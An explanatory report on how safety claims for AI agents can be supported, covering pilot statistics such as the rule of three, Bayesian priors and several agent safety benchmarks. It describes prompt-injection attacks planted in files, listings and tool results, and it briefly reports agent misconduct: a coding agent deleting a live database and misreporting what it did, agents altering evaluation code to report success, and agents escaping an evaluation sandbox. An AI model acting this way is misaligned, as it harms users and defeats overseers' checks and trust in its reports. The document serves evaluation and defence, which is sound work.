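# What evidence can show that an AI agent system is safe: controlled tests, pilots and wide use

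## Agents, safety claims and the kinds of evidence offered for them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on other systems. For example, an agent with access to a payments system can issue a refund itself, rather than draft a refund letter for a clerk to check as a chatbot might. Companies sell agents that browse the web, write and run code, answer customers and update business records. Anyone who releases, buys or regulates such a product needs some reason to believe it is safe. Four kinds of evidence are offered, and they support different conclusions: laboratory tests, small trials with real users, records of past use, and arguments from the system's design.

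Agents carry greater risk because their errors can take effect directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, points out that an agent's failure can do harm before anyone has a chance to step in. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists several reported cases. In one, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze and then gave a misleading account of what it had done.

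Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included a system only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, make real changes through tools, and handle more than one kind of loosely specified task.

### What an architecture adds to a model

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot change a file or send a payment. The software that lets it do so is called a harness or scaffold, and Bisconti and colleagues describe the whole system as a triple of model, harness and environment. The three interact in a loop. The harness gives the model a description of the current situation. The model returns text and, often, a request for an action. The harness checks the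 request against its rules and runs or blocks it. If the action runs, the environment may change, and the result goes into the next call to the model.

An agent architecture is the arrangement of models, instructions, tools, memory, permissions and human checks in such a system. Many different systems can share one architecture, and each of its parts alters what can go wrong:

- Tools fix which actions are possible at all. A model with a full command line carries other risks than the same model with a few structured file operations.
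- Permissions limit how far those actions reach, for instance to one folder or one customer's account.
- Memory carries information forward, so that a false entry planted today can steer an action next week.
- Human checks vary widely. Staufer and colleagues found command-line agents that ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.
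- Other agents may share the work. Errors can then pass from one to the next, and agents with the same underlying model may fail in the same way at the same time.

Tests that hold the model fixed show how much its surroundings matter. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent would meet along the way, such as a configuration file or a web page. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Yin and colleagues, who found across 750 tasks for embodied agents that architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

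A safety test of a model alone is a poor guide to the safety of an agent built on it. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared five scientific agents with their underlying models tested alone. Some combinations of agent and model complied with harmful requests more often than the model alone, and others less often. They recommend a new test whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic that coordinates them changes.

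### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose a firm tries out a billing-support agent on some of its customers and sees no serious trouble. It might conclude that the agent is safe for billing questions from similar customers, which is a claim about one configuration in one use. It might say that the agent is safe, which covers every use a buyer could find for it, including languages, account types and tools that the trial didn't include. Or it might say that the agent's architecture is safe, which covers every system with the same design, including those that use other models and other companies' instructions.

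The trial bears directly on only the narrowest of these claims. Extending its result to the architecture is an especially large inference. Bai and colleagues report that moving from OpenClaw to Hermes cut the attack success rate by more than half with GLM-5.2 but raised it from 54.0% to 65.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so neither harness was safer for both models. Another obstacle is practical, because there may be no party that can vouch for the whole system. Staufer and colleagues describe platforms on which business customers assemble their own agents, so the platform's owner cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

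Even the narrow claim is too imprecise to test. A safety claim here is a statement that a named harm will occur no more often than a stated rate, for a stated system, use and period. It also needs a level of confidence, because a finite number of observations cannot establish a rate exactly. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) works through an example with all six parts. The table compares that example with the vague claim it could replace.

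| Part | "Our support agent is safe" becomes |
|---|---|
| Harm | Materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| Rate | Below 2.5% of conversations |
| Use | Billing disputes from a described population of customers; the system reads a restricted account summary and cannot change accounts |
| Version | One fixed combination of model, instructions, document retrieval, filters and permissions |
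| Period | Until a stated review date, or sooner if the service, its users or the scoring changes materially |
| Confidence | The upper bound, meaning the highest failure rate that the observations have not ruled out at 95% confidence, lies below 2.5% |

The threshold is hypothetical, and Zhao does not recommend it for any real service, but the example shows how such a claim can fail. If the observed failure rate were 1.8% and the upper bound were 2.9%, the evidence would not support acceptance, although the true rate might still be below 2.5%.

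Zhao's service only answers questions and suggests when to involve a person. If it could also issue refunds, most of the table would need rewriting. The list of harms would include wrong payments, the permissions would change, and the unit to count would be the whole task, including its intermediate actions, because an agent can reach the right final answer and still cause harm along the way.

### Who sets the tasks and who bears the risk

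In a controlled evaluation, the evaluator sets the tasks, the environment and the scoring. In *HarnessRisk*, a typical case, Bai and colleagues rebuilt the same starting state before every run, cut off the outside network, and replaced payment and messaging services with mock versions, so no customer could lose money. They knew in advance what a failure would look like. They ran each case three times, which gave 384 complete records for each combination of model and harness, and had another model grade the records.

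A pilot is limited real use, with restricted users, tasks or permissions, meant to inform a decision about wider use. Here the participants bring their own tasks, within limits that the organiser draws, and they and the people they deal with bear the risk. The organiser can usually log everything and have staff review a good part of it, but no answer key exists, and somebody has to judge after the fact whether a given outcome was a failure. (Bengio and colleagues also speak of piloting systems in sandboxed environments; where no real users take part, such a trial is closer to a controlled evaluation.)

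Operating experience is the record of what a system did in ordinary use across many settings. Users, some with bad intentions, choose the tasks, and anyone affected by the system's actions may be harmed. There can be an enormous amount of evidence, but its quality depends on what logs, complaints and incident reports happen to record. Zhao warns that user feedback is selective. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit, for 12 of the 30 products in their index.

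### Matching the evidence to the claim

What connects a test to a claim about use is the operational profile: the kinds of demand that a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. In the simplest case, where a given demand always leads to the same result, the probability of failure on the next demand is

failure probability = Σ P(x) × F(x),

where P(x) is the share of demands that are of type x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that type and 0 if it does not. The same system can therefore have different failure rates for different users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which the model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. For a user whose questions resemble the first set four times out of five, simple weighting gives about 84% correct answers. Reverse the proportions and it gives about 62%, with no change to the model at all.

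A test result can support a claim about use only if two further conditions hold. The test must measure the property it is said to measure (construct validity), and the result must hold outside the conditions in which it was obtained (external validity). Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, treat the path from a test to a decision as a series of inferences: from score to capability, from capability to usefulness in practice, and from capability to safe deployment. They read hundreds of agent logs and the reports of several testing bodies, and found failures in every one of these inferences.

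Construct validity, which they call internal validity, fails when agents look up the answers to a security exercise on a blog or alter the evaluation code so that it reports success. It can also fail when a missing tool makes a capable agent look incompetent. In one study they cite, the maintainers of software projects would have rejected half of the solutions that had passed a well-known coding test, which puts the test's external validity in doubt. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, also threatens external validity.

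An agent that does nothing causes no harm, so a low rate of harm in a safety test is informative only alongside a measure of how much work the agent got done. Bisconti and colleagues found that one harness reduced the rate of unsafe file changes by the model GPT-5.3 to 3.8%, but it also suppressed harmless actions that users had asked for.

Whether the tasks in a test should resemble ordinary use depends on the test's purpose. A fault-finding test, which Zhao calls debug testing, seeks to provoke failures so that engineers can fix them, and it favours hard, odd or suspicious cases. An acceptance test samples cases that resemble intended use, so that assessors can estimate the failure rate there. Zhao compares the two to driving lessons and the driving examination. The instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, while the examiner follows a set protocol, under conditions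 meant to resemble normal driving, to reach a decision. Because lessons concentrate on the learner's weaknesses, the number of mistakes made in them would be a poor basis for predicting how the learner will later drive.

Faults differ hugely in how often they cause failures. Zhao takes the classic example from a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Developers can therefore repair many faults with almost no gain in safety, and a system with many known faults may still be dependable.

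*HarnessRisk* plants an attack in every case, so its 12.6% score for GLM-5.2 in Nanobot does not estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong. Evaluators can sometimes estimate that rate from fault-finding results by weighting each case by how common it is in practice. But they must know how they drew the cases, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of demand that the test left out.

Reliability, safety and security also need separate evidence. Zhao defines reliability as sustained performance of the required service, safety as freedom from intolerable harm, and security as protection against threats, including deliberate attack. A system can do well on one and badly on another. Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI) and its Korean counterpart tested agents on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, and found that agents could complete the task and still mishandle data. In *V³AST-Bench*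 (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, models of comparable competence had markedly different safety outcomes. In *HarnessRisk*, GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw finished the user's task in 95.3% of runs and explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2%, yet the attack still succeeded in more than half. Security is the hardest of the three to measure with a simple rate, because attackers adapt to the defences they meet and need not follow any operational profile.

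### The gap in the evidence on agents

Bengio and colleagues, whose review covers work published before December 2025, report that there are few systematic evaluations of agents' reliability and that these lack common standards. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. It is unclear how far older research on software agents applies to agents that run on language models.

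They place this within a wider "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. Many benchmarks do not accurately measure what they are meant to measure. Good scores also do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. In one study, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed much the same. And no test before release can cover every way a system may fail. They add that evaluations of agents have similar limitations.

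Developers publish little of what they know about the safety of their agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products at the end of 2025 and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card, the developer's own account of a system's risks and tests, that dealt specifically with the agent rather than the model inside it. New agent benchmarks have appeared since, including *HarnessRisk* and *Boiling the Frog*, but these two are fault-finding tests. Zhao, whose proposals concern language-model services, thinks a full framework for agent reliability still needs to be developed.

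People who accept all of this still disagree about what a safety claim should rest on. Defenders of controlled evaluations hold that well-designed tests can support one, since an evaluator can repeat them and stage dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Advocates of pilots and gradual release prefer to widen real use in steps, using the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Others are more demanding and accept only wide and varied operating experience, because they think rare failures and unforeseen uses will not show up anywhere else. Still others rely mainly on design and argument, and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

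## What a run of trials without a failure can show

The same arithmetic applies to all four positions. Suppose a retailer builds an agent that reads refund requests, checks them against past orders and pays out money. In a pilot, the agent handles 2,000 requests, and the staff who review its work find no serious error, such as a payment to the wrong person. The retailer now wants the agent to handle all of its refund requests, about 10,000 a day. The true failure rate could still be above zero, so the retailer needs to know how high it could be given the pilot's result.

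### Deriving the bound

Let p be the chance that the agent makes a serious error on any one request. If p is the same for every request, and the outcome of one request has no bearing on the next, then the chance of n requests in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

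(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the refund agent it gives 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The pilot result is therefore compatible with up to 15 serious errors a day if the agent handles 10,000 requests a day.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.15% or higher, a pilot of this size would have no failures at most one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.15%.

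Other levels of confidence change only the numerator, to about 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) states that, at 99% confidence, showing that safety software fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing no more than once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

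A lower confidence level can be reasonable when little depends on the result. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, argue this for early medical trials, where a good result leads only to another trial. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug are expected to lose some hearing, and researchers want to screen add-on treatments that might prevent it. If seven patients take an add-on and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. So very small pilots can rule out very high failure rates. Carter and Woolson also warn against concluding from such data that a treatment is harmless.

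### What a clean pilot can miss

Suppose the refund agent has a flaw that causes a serious error in one of every 10,000 requests on average. The chance that a pilot of 2,000 requests has no such error is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. Most pilots of this size would therefore not reveal the flaw, yet at full volume it would cause a serious error about once a day.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the retailer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is 150 pilots of the same size, or a month of its entire refund traffic, so it would have to release the agent first to gather the evidence. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to calculate the very large mileages self-driving cars would need to demonstrate their safety. Butler and Finelli used it in 1993 to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software.

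The bound is a worst case, and it overstates the rate one should expect. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after a run without failures. This is a simple approximation to the value that minimises the largest expected error. For the refund agent it gives 0.02%, or two serious errors a day instead of 15. They want a figure that hospitals can use to compare an old procedure with a new one, and they point out that combining several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. A similar problem occurs in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, using the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials can make some of them look more common than they are.

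The retailer might sensibly budget for two errors a day. But a safety claim is a claim that the rate is below some limit, so the relevant number is the upper bound.

### One failure, and what a repair does to the count

If the reviewers find one serious error among the 2,000 requests, the calculation has to include both ways of seeing at most one failure:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05.

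For large n, the solution is about 4.74/n, so a single failure raises the bound by more than half, from 0.15% to 0.24%. Each further failure raises it by somewhat less than the one before.

| Serious errors in 2,000 requests | 95% upper bound | Errors a day at 10,000 requests | Trials needed to support 1 in 100,000 with this many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 15 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 24 | 474,000 |
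| 2 | 0.31% | 31 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 0.39% | 39 | 775,000 |

The retailer will want to fix whatever went wrong. Suppose the agent made its error on the 100th request, the engineers rewrote an instruction, and the next 2,000 requests produced no errors. For critical systems, Littlewood advises treating the repaired program as a new one, because a bad fix can do more damage than the fault it was meant to remove. Only the 2,000 requests since the repair would count, and the bound would be 0.15%.

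*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) points to a more cautious rule from Littlewood and Wright, which counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing. The retailer would then have one failure in 2,100 requests and a bound of about 0.23%. Neither rule allows the retailer to delete the failure and keep the earlier successes.

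### Requests that are not independent

So far each request has counted as a separate piece of evidence. But suppose the 2,000 requests came from only 20 users, 100 from each. One user's requests tend to involve the same kinds of order, use the same language and describe problems in the same way. If the agent handles one of them without failing, it will probably handle the rest.

Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, here called r, which is 0 if two outcomes from the same user are no more alike than any other two and 1 if they are always identical. With m requests per user, n requests are worth about

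n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Even a small correlation matters when m is large. With r = 0.05, the refund pilot is worth 2,000/5.95, or about 336 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.15% to about 0.9%. That is 90 serious errors a day. (The formula describes the variance of an average, so for a run with no failures it gives a rough guide and not an exact limit.)

More requests from the same users add little evidence. If the 20 users sent 1,000 requests each instead of 100, the 20,000 requests would be equivalent to about 393 independent trials, up from 336. No number of requests from these users could be equivalent to more than 400. Recruiting 20 more users at 100 requests each would double the 336 to 672. A retailer that can review only a fixed number of requests should therefore spread them over as many users as it can.

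A pilot without a failure gives no information about r, since every outcome is the same. The retailer has to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps an earlier system that did fail, or report the bound for several values. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Salako and Zhao in which small departures from independence significantly affected conservative reliability claims.

Agents create links between trials that a simple question-answering service does not. An agent with memory may store a wrong note about refund policy in one session and act on it in many later ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, restrict their statistical method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and say that workflows in which memory or tool use links one outcome to the next need a fundamentally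 different model. Requests from different users can also be linked, and Zhao lists shared incidents, snapshots of retrieved documents and routes through the serving system as causes. If the whole refund pilot ran in one quiet fortnight under one version of the refund policy, all its trials shared those conditions and in that respect count as one.

Repeated runs of the same test case need similar care. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran each of about 90 safety prompts many times, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on another attempt. Models with similar scores after three runs per prompt had substantially different failure rates with more runs. Broadwater treats the runs as independent but cautions that correlation between them would make the stated uncertainty too small. Adding runs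 also measures only how the model varies on those prompts.

### What earlier knowledge can add, and how far to trust it

The rule of three leaves out what the retailer knew before the pilot. A Bayesian analysis includes this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each failure rate before the pilot. Combining the prior with the pilot data gives a posterior, which does support statements such as "the rate is below 0.15% with 95% probability".

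Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a prior can change an estimate of risk. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging with no serious reaction, and the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But doctors know that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues take 0.15% as the average of their prior and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Combining this prior with the 167 results lowers the 95% limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

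Much of that gain comes from the shape of the prior. A different prior with the same average of 0.15% would give a limit of about 0.36%. Priors meant to express ignorance also give different limits when no failure has occurred. For the refund agent, a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives a limit of 0.15%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.10%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst can't avoid judgement by picking a supposedly neutral prior, and should state openly what is known.

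They also show that a conservative bound on one probability can lead to a less cautious estimate of another. A newborn, the daughter of one of the three, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening programme. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate makes a real disease look less likely, because it gives her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with about 5% using the average of a considered posterior.

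An upper bound is thus the wrong figure to use in every later calculation. Deciding whether to release an AI agent is different, though, because the person who wants approval often also supplies the prior. The contrast agent had a predecessor whose risk had been measured, but a new refund agent may have no predecessor, and the staff who built it will tend to think well of it.

Conservative Bayesian inference responds to this problem. Assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend with evidence, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

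Suppose the retailer can defend a single statement, that before the pilot it was 90% sure the error rate was at most 1 in 10,000. It would like to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000, where a clean pilot had an 82% chance, and the other 10% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where it had a 14% chance. Bayes' rule gives

(0.9 × 0.82) / (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.14) = 98%.

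So the pilot raises confidence in the weaker claim from 90% to 98%. Confidence in the stronger claim of 1 in 10,000 stays at 90%, because the remaining 10% of the probability could sit just above 1 in 10,000, where a clean pilot is almost exactly as likely as at 1 in 10,000 itself. One serious error would reduce the guaranteed confidence in either claim to zero, because the least favourable prior would then put the whole 90% at a rate of zero, which the error has ruled out.

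Salako and Muhammad work out this kind of worst case for predictions about future demands. In one example, the assessor wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, and assume the least favourable prior that fits them. The requirement rises to about 39,000 to 47,000 demands, depending on where they set the boundary between the upper two ranges. If one demand fails, the assessor needs 9,229 demands in total with the uniform prior and about 52,000 to 63,000 in the worst case. With some other boundaries, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

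So in their example, roughly nine-tenths of the conservative requirement replaces assumptions implicit in the uniform prior. The method still requires judgement, because the partial beliefs strongly influence the result and somebody has to justify them. Salako and Muhammad mention analysed code, the quality of the development process and successful operation elsewhere as possible grounds.

Even under the more favorable uniform prior, a run without failures is weak evidence about a much longer period. Littlewood cites the result that a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again without one. By the same reasoning, the refund agent has a 50% chance of handling another 2,000 requests without a serious error, and about a one-in-six chance of getting through its first full day without one.

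### Testing hard cases on purpose

If failures cluster in certain kinds of request, an evaluator can test more of those and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. The evaluator weights each test case by dividing that kind of request's share of real use by its share of the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed cases' weights divided by the total number of test cases.

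Suppose 1% of refund requests are hard, perhaps because the customer paid partly with a gift card and has already had a partial refund. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about 20 hard ones. The retailer instead tests 1,000 hard requests and 1,000 ordinary ones, and finds five serious errors, all on hard requests. The raw failure rate is 0.25%. But hard requests make up half of the test and only 1% of real use, so each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate in real use is therefore 5 × 0.02/2,000, which is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. A random sample of 2,000 would probably have contained no failures.

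*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the correction with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses mostly dogs measures 86%. Once they weight their results by the real ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, both get 90.7%.

The weights have to be right, because if hard requests make up 3% of real traffic instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate roughly triples. The hard cases in the test must also resemble those that customers send, since engineers who invent unusually difficult ones will overestimate the failure rate.

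Oversampling hard cases makes the estimate more precise only if the evaluator also has other grounds for believing that ordinary cases are safe. Each ordinary request in this test has a weight of 1.98, so a single error among them would have raised the estimate about twentyfold, to 0.1%. The retailer saw no errors in 1,000 ordinary requests, but by the rule of three their error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The upper bound for all traffic is therefore about 0.3%, twice as high as after the plain pilot. Oversampling also offers no protection against a kind of failure that nobody thought to classify as hard.

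Weighting also doesn't work for every form of stress. Broadwater raises the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, to bring out failures sooner. This changes how the model behaves on a given request, so weighting results by how often each request occurs in real use can't correct for it. Broadwater uses the highest temperature only for calibration and compares models at lower ones.

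### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

Adams's IBM study showed that the number of problems found and fixed is a poor guide to the failure rate, though developers often use it to support a safety claim. Littlewood reproduces the study's main table, which sorts the faults of the nine products into eight classes by how often they cause trouble. The mean time to occurrence is 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, for the rarest class and 19 months for the most frequent.

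Dividing each class's share of faults by its mean time to failure gives its share of failures. In the first product, the class whose faults each cause failures least often makes up 34.2% of the faults but causes less than 1% of the failures, while the class whose faults each cause them most often makes up only 0.7% of the faults and causes about 42% of the failures.

Testing tends to find the troublesome faults first because they show up more often. The faults that remain are harder to find and less worth removing. In Littlewood's figures for a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold.

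Faults that are each rare can still matter when there are many of them. If the refund agent had 1,000 separate faults that each caused a serious error once in ten million requests, it would make a serious error about once in 10,000 requests, and the pilot would again have an 82% chance of finishing without one. A rare fault also matters more when a system runs on many machines. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about once a year across 5,000 machines.

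### Errors that the reviewers miss

The bound applies only to failures that somebody recognised. If reviewers catch only a share s of serious errors, a clean record limits s × p, so the bound on p is 3/(s × n). The retailer's bound is 0.30% if reviewers catch half of the agent's serious errors, and 0.75%, or 75 errors a day, if they catch one in five. For some failures, such as when a customer receives too much money and doesn't report it, s may be close to zero. The pilot then shows almost nothing about those failures, however many requests it covered.

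Medical researchers know this problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who meet a report of zero adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* examined 37 studies, three of which reported no adverse events without describing any method for detecting them.

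Many evaluators now use another model to judge an agent. Zhao notes that these judges can favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, or answers like their own, and that agreement between judges cannot expose a bias they share. Human reviewers also miss errors. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of the models' mistakes, particularly on difficult questions.

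That last pattern is a problem because the agent probably also goes wrong most often on difficult requests. Littlewood describes a similar effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. The programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors on average may catch a much smaller share of the errors that a good agent still makes.

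False alarms distort the record in the other direction. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of correct refunds will raise about ten false alarms in 2,000 requests. If the retailer counts them all as errors, the agent looks much worse than it is. If staff review the alarms and dismiss the false ones, they may dismiss a real error too. This review can only lower the error count, because nobody rechecks the requests that raised no alarm.

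The retailer can measure s by planting known errors among the cases under review. If the reviewers catch all of 20 planted errors, s is at least 86% at 95% confidence, and the bound rises from 0.15% to about 0.17%. Because the new bound combines two uncertain estimates, its confidence level is slightly less than 95%, though never less than 90%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own, but after a pilot with no recorded failures the retailer has no examples to copy.

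## The view that controlled evaluations can carry the claim

In a laboratory, the retailer could avoid several of the problems that weakened its pilot. An evaluator who writes the refund requests herself knows which payments would be wrong, so she doesn't depend on reviewers to notice them. If she suspects that a rare kind of request causes the agent to make mistakes, she can send it a thousand times in an afternoon. After the engineers rewrite an instruction, she can restore the same orders and customers and rerun the whole test. Advocates of controlled evaluation think that well-designed tests can be enough to support a safety claim before any customer uses the agent.

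### What an evaluator can control

Two agents in a pilot deal with different customers, so the one with fewer errors may have had easier requests. In a controlled test, both start from the same state and face the same requests, so any difference in their results comes from the agents or from chance. The evaluator can also change one part of the system, such as the model, while keeping the tools and permissions the same.

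Nobody outside the test should come to harm, because the payments and customers are simulated. This depends on the test being isolated from real systems. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that isolation had failed in July, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face.

The biggest gain comes from staging rare and hostile conditions. Suppose fraudsters attack the refund agent by hiding instructions in the notes on an order, and at most one request in 1,000 contains such an attack. The pilot of 2,000 requests would have included about two at most. In the laboratory, the evaluator stages 300 attacks and the agent makes no wrong payment. By the rule of three, at most 1% of such attacks succeed, so they cause a wrong payment in at most 0.01 × 0.001 of all requests, or 1 in 100,000. To support the same figure from ordinary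 traffic, the evaluator would need 300,000 requests without a failure.

The result covers only wrong payments that this kind of attack causes. It relies on the estimate of one attack in 1,000 requests and assumes the staged attacks are at least as good as the real ones.

### One test from task to score

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order food, help customers in shops and book travel. It built on VitaBench, an existing simulation of such services. In one case, a user with a food allergy wants something delivered.

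The evaluators start with one of 15 rules of conduct that they derived from general principles, such as protecting the user's interests. Each rule is specific enough for an observer to check. Here the rule is not to order a product that contains the allergen. They then decide how an attacker might reach the agent: through the user's request, the environment (such as a product listing), the agent's memory, the results a tool returns, or the agent's own instructions. In the allergy case, they planted misleading information in the product's data.

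The agent then carries out the task while a second model plays the user and replies at each turn. The test records every step. In this example, the agent recognised the allergy but relied on the planted information and ordered the unsafe product.

The whole record gets a score of 1 if the agent broke the rule and 0 if it did not. The model GPT-4.1 gave each verdict and two people checked it independently, which led to corrections in fewer than 5% of cases. When Zheng and colleagues tried another model as the judge, its verdicts differed from GPT-4.1's in 3.4% of cases.

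The full test has 750 tasks, 50 for each of the five routes of attack in each of the three services. Across all tasks, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on which of seven agents they targeted. The evaluators chose to give every route equal weight in these averages. In the in-store tasks, attacks through the environment succeeded 14% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 16% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks through tool results or the agent's own instructions succeeded more than 80% of the time against four of the agents. For a company whose attackers can only edit product listings, the rates for the environment route are therefore more relevant than the averages. Each of those rates comes from only 50 tasks, and eight successful attacks in 50 tasks, or 16%, is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 29%.

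### What four well-known benchmarks measure

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes dozens of such tests. Four of them appear often in arguments about agent safety, and each puts the model in a different situation. Two concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while doing another task.

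| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as a good result | How evaluators score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A user openly asks for something harmful that takes several steps, such as fraud; 110 basic tasks and 104 synthetic tools | The agent refuses, or tries and fails | Criteria that people wrote for each task, with a language model's help in applying them |
| InjecAgent | A user makes a harmless request, and a tool returns text with a planted instruction; 1,054 cases | The agent does not call the tool that the attacker wants | Fixed rules |
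| AgentDojo | The same kind of attack, during simulated work with email, banking, travel and office tools; 97 tasks and 629 attack cases | The attack fails; a separate score records whether the user's task succeeds | Checks on the final state of the simulated environment |
| R-Judge | A model reads the record of another agent's work; 571 records in the current version | The model tells safe records from unsafe ones | Comparison with the correct labels |

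Only AgentDojo measures useful work alongside safety. GPT-4o completed 69% of the benchmark's tasks in normal conditions and 50% under attack, a drop that a score for safety alone would not show.

For the refund agent, InjecAgent and AgentDojo are relevant to fraud through order notes, and AgentHarm is relevant to customers who ask for help with a crime. None of the four tests measures how often the agent pays the wrong person through ordinary error.

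### When a hard test supports a claim about easier conditions

Evaluators often make a test harsher than anything they expect in use. They argue that an agent that stays safe in such a test should also stay safe in milder conditions, much as a bridge that holds twice its permitted load should hold the permitted load.

The argument has a precise form. Let F now be the chance that the agent fails on a given kind of demand. Then

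failure probability in use = Σ P(x) × F(x) ≤ the highest F(s),

where s ranges over the conditions in the test. The inequality holds if, for every kind of demand x in use, the test includes some condition s on which the agent is at least as likely to fail. Evaluators who can establish this no longer need to know how often each kind of demand occurs.

This condition is hard to meet because a test has to be harder for the agent, and a situation that looks worse to a person may not be harder for the agent. An open request for help with fraud looks worse than a misleading product listing, but it is easier to recognise. Zheng and colleagues compared their results with AgentHarm and found that models which seem safe when users make openly malicious requests can still be quite vulnerable during ordinary errands. Li and colleagues suggest that refusing a harmful request and resisting a planted instruction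 draw on different abilities.

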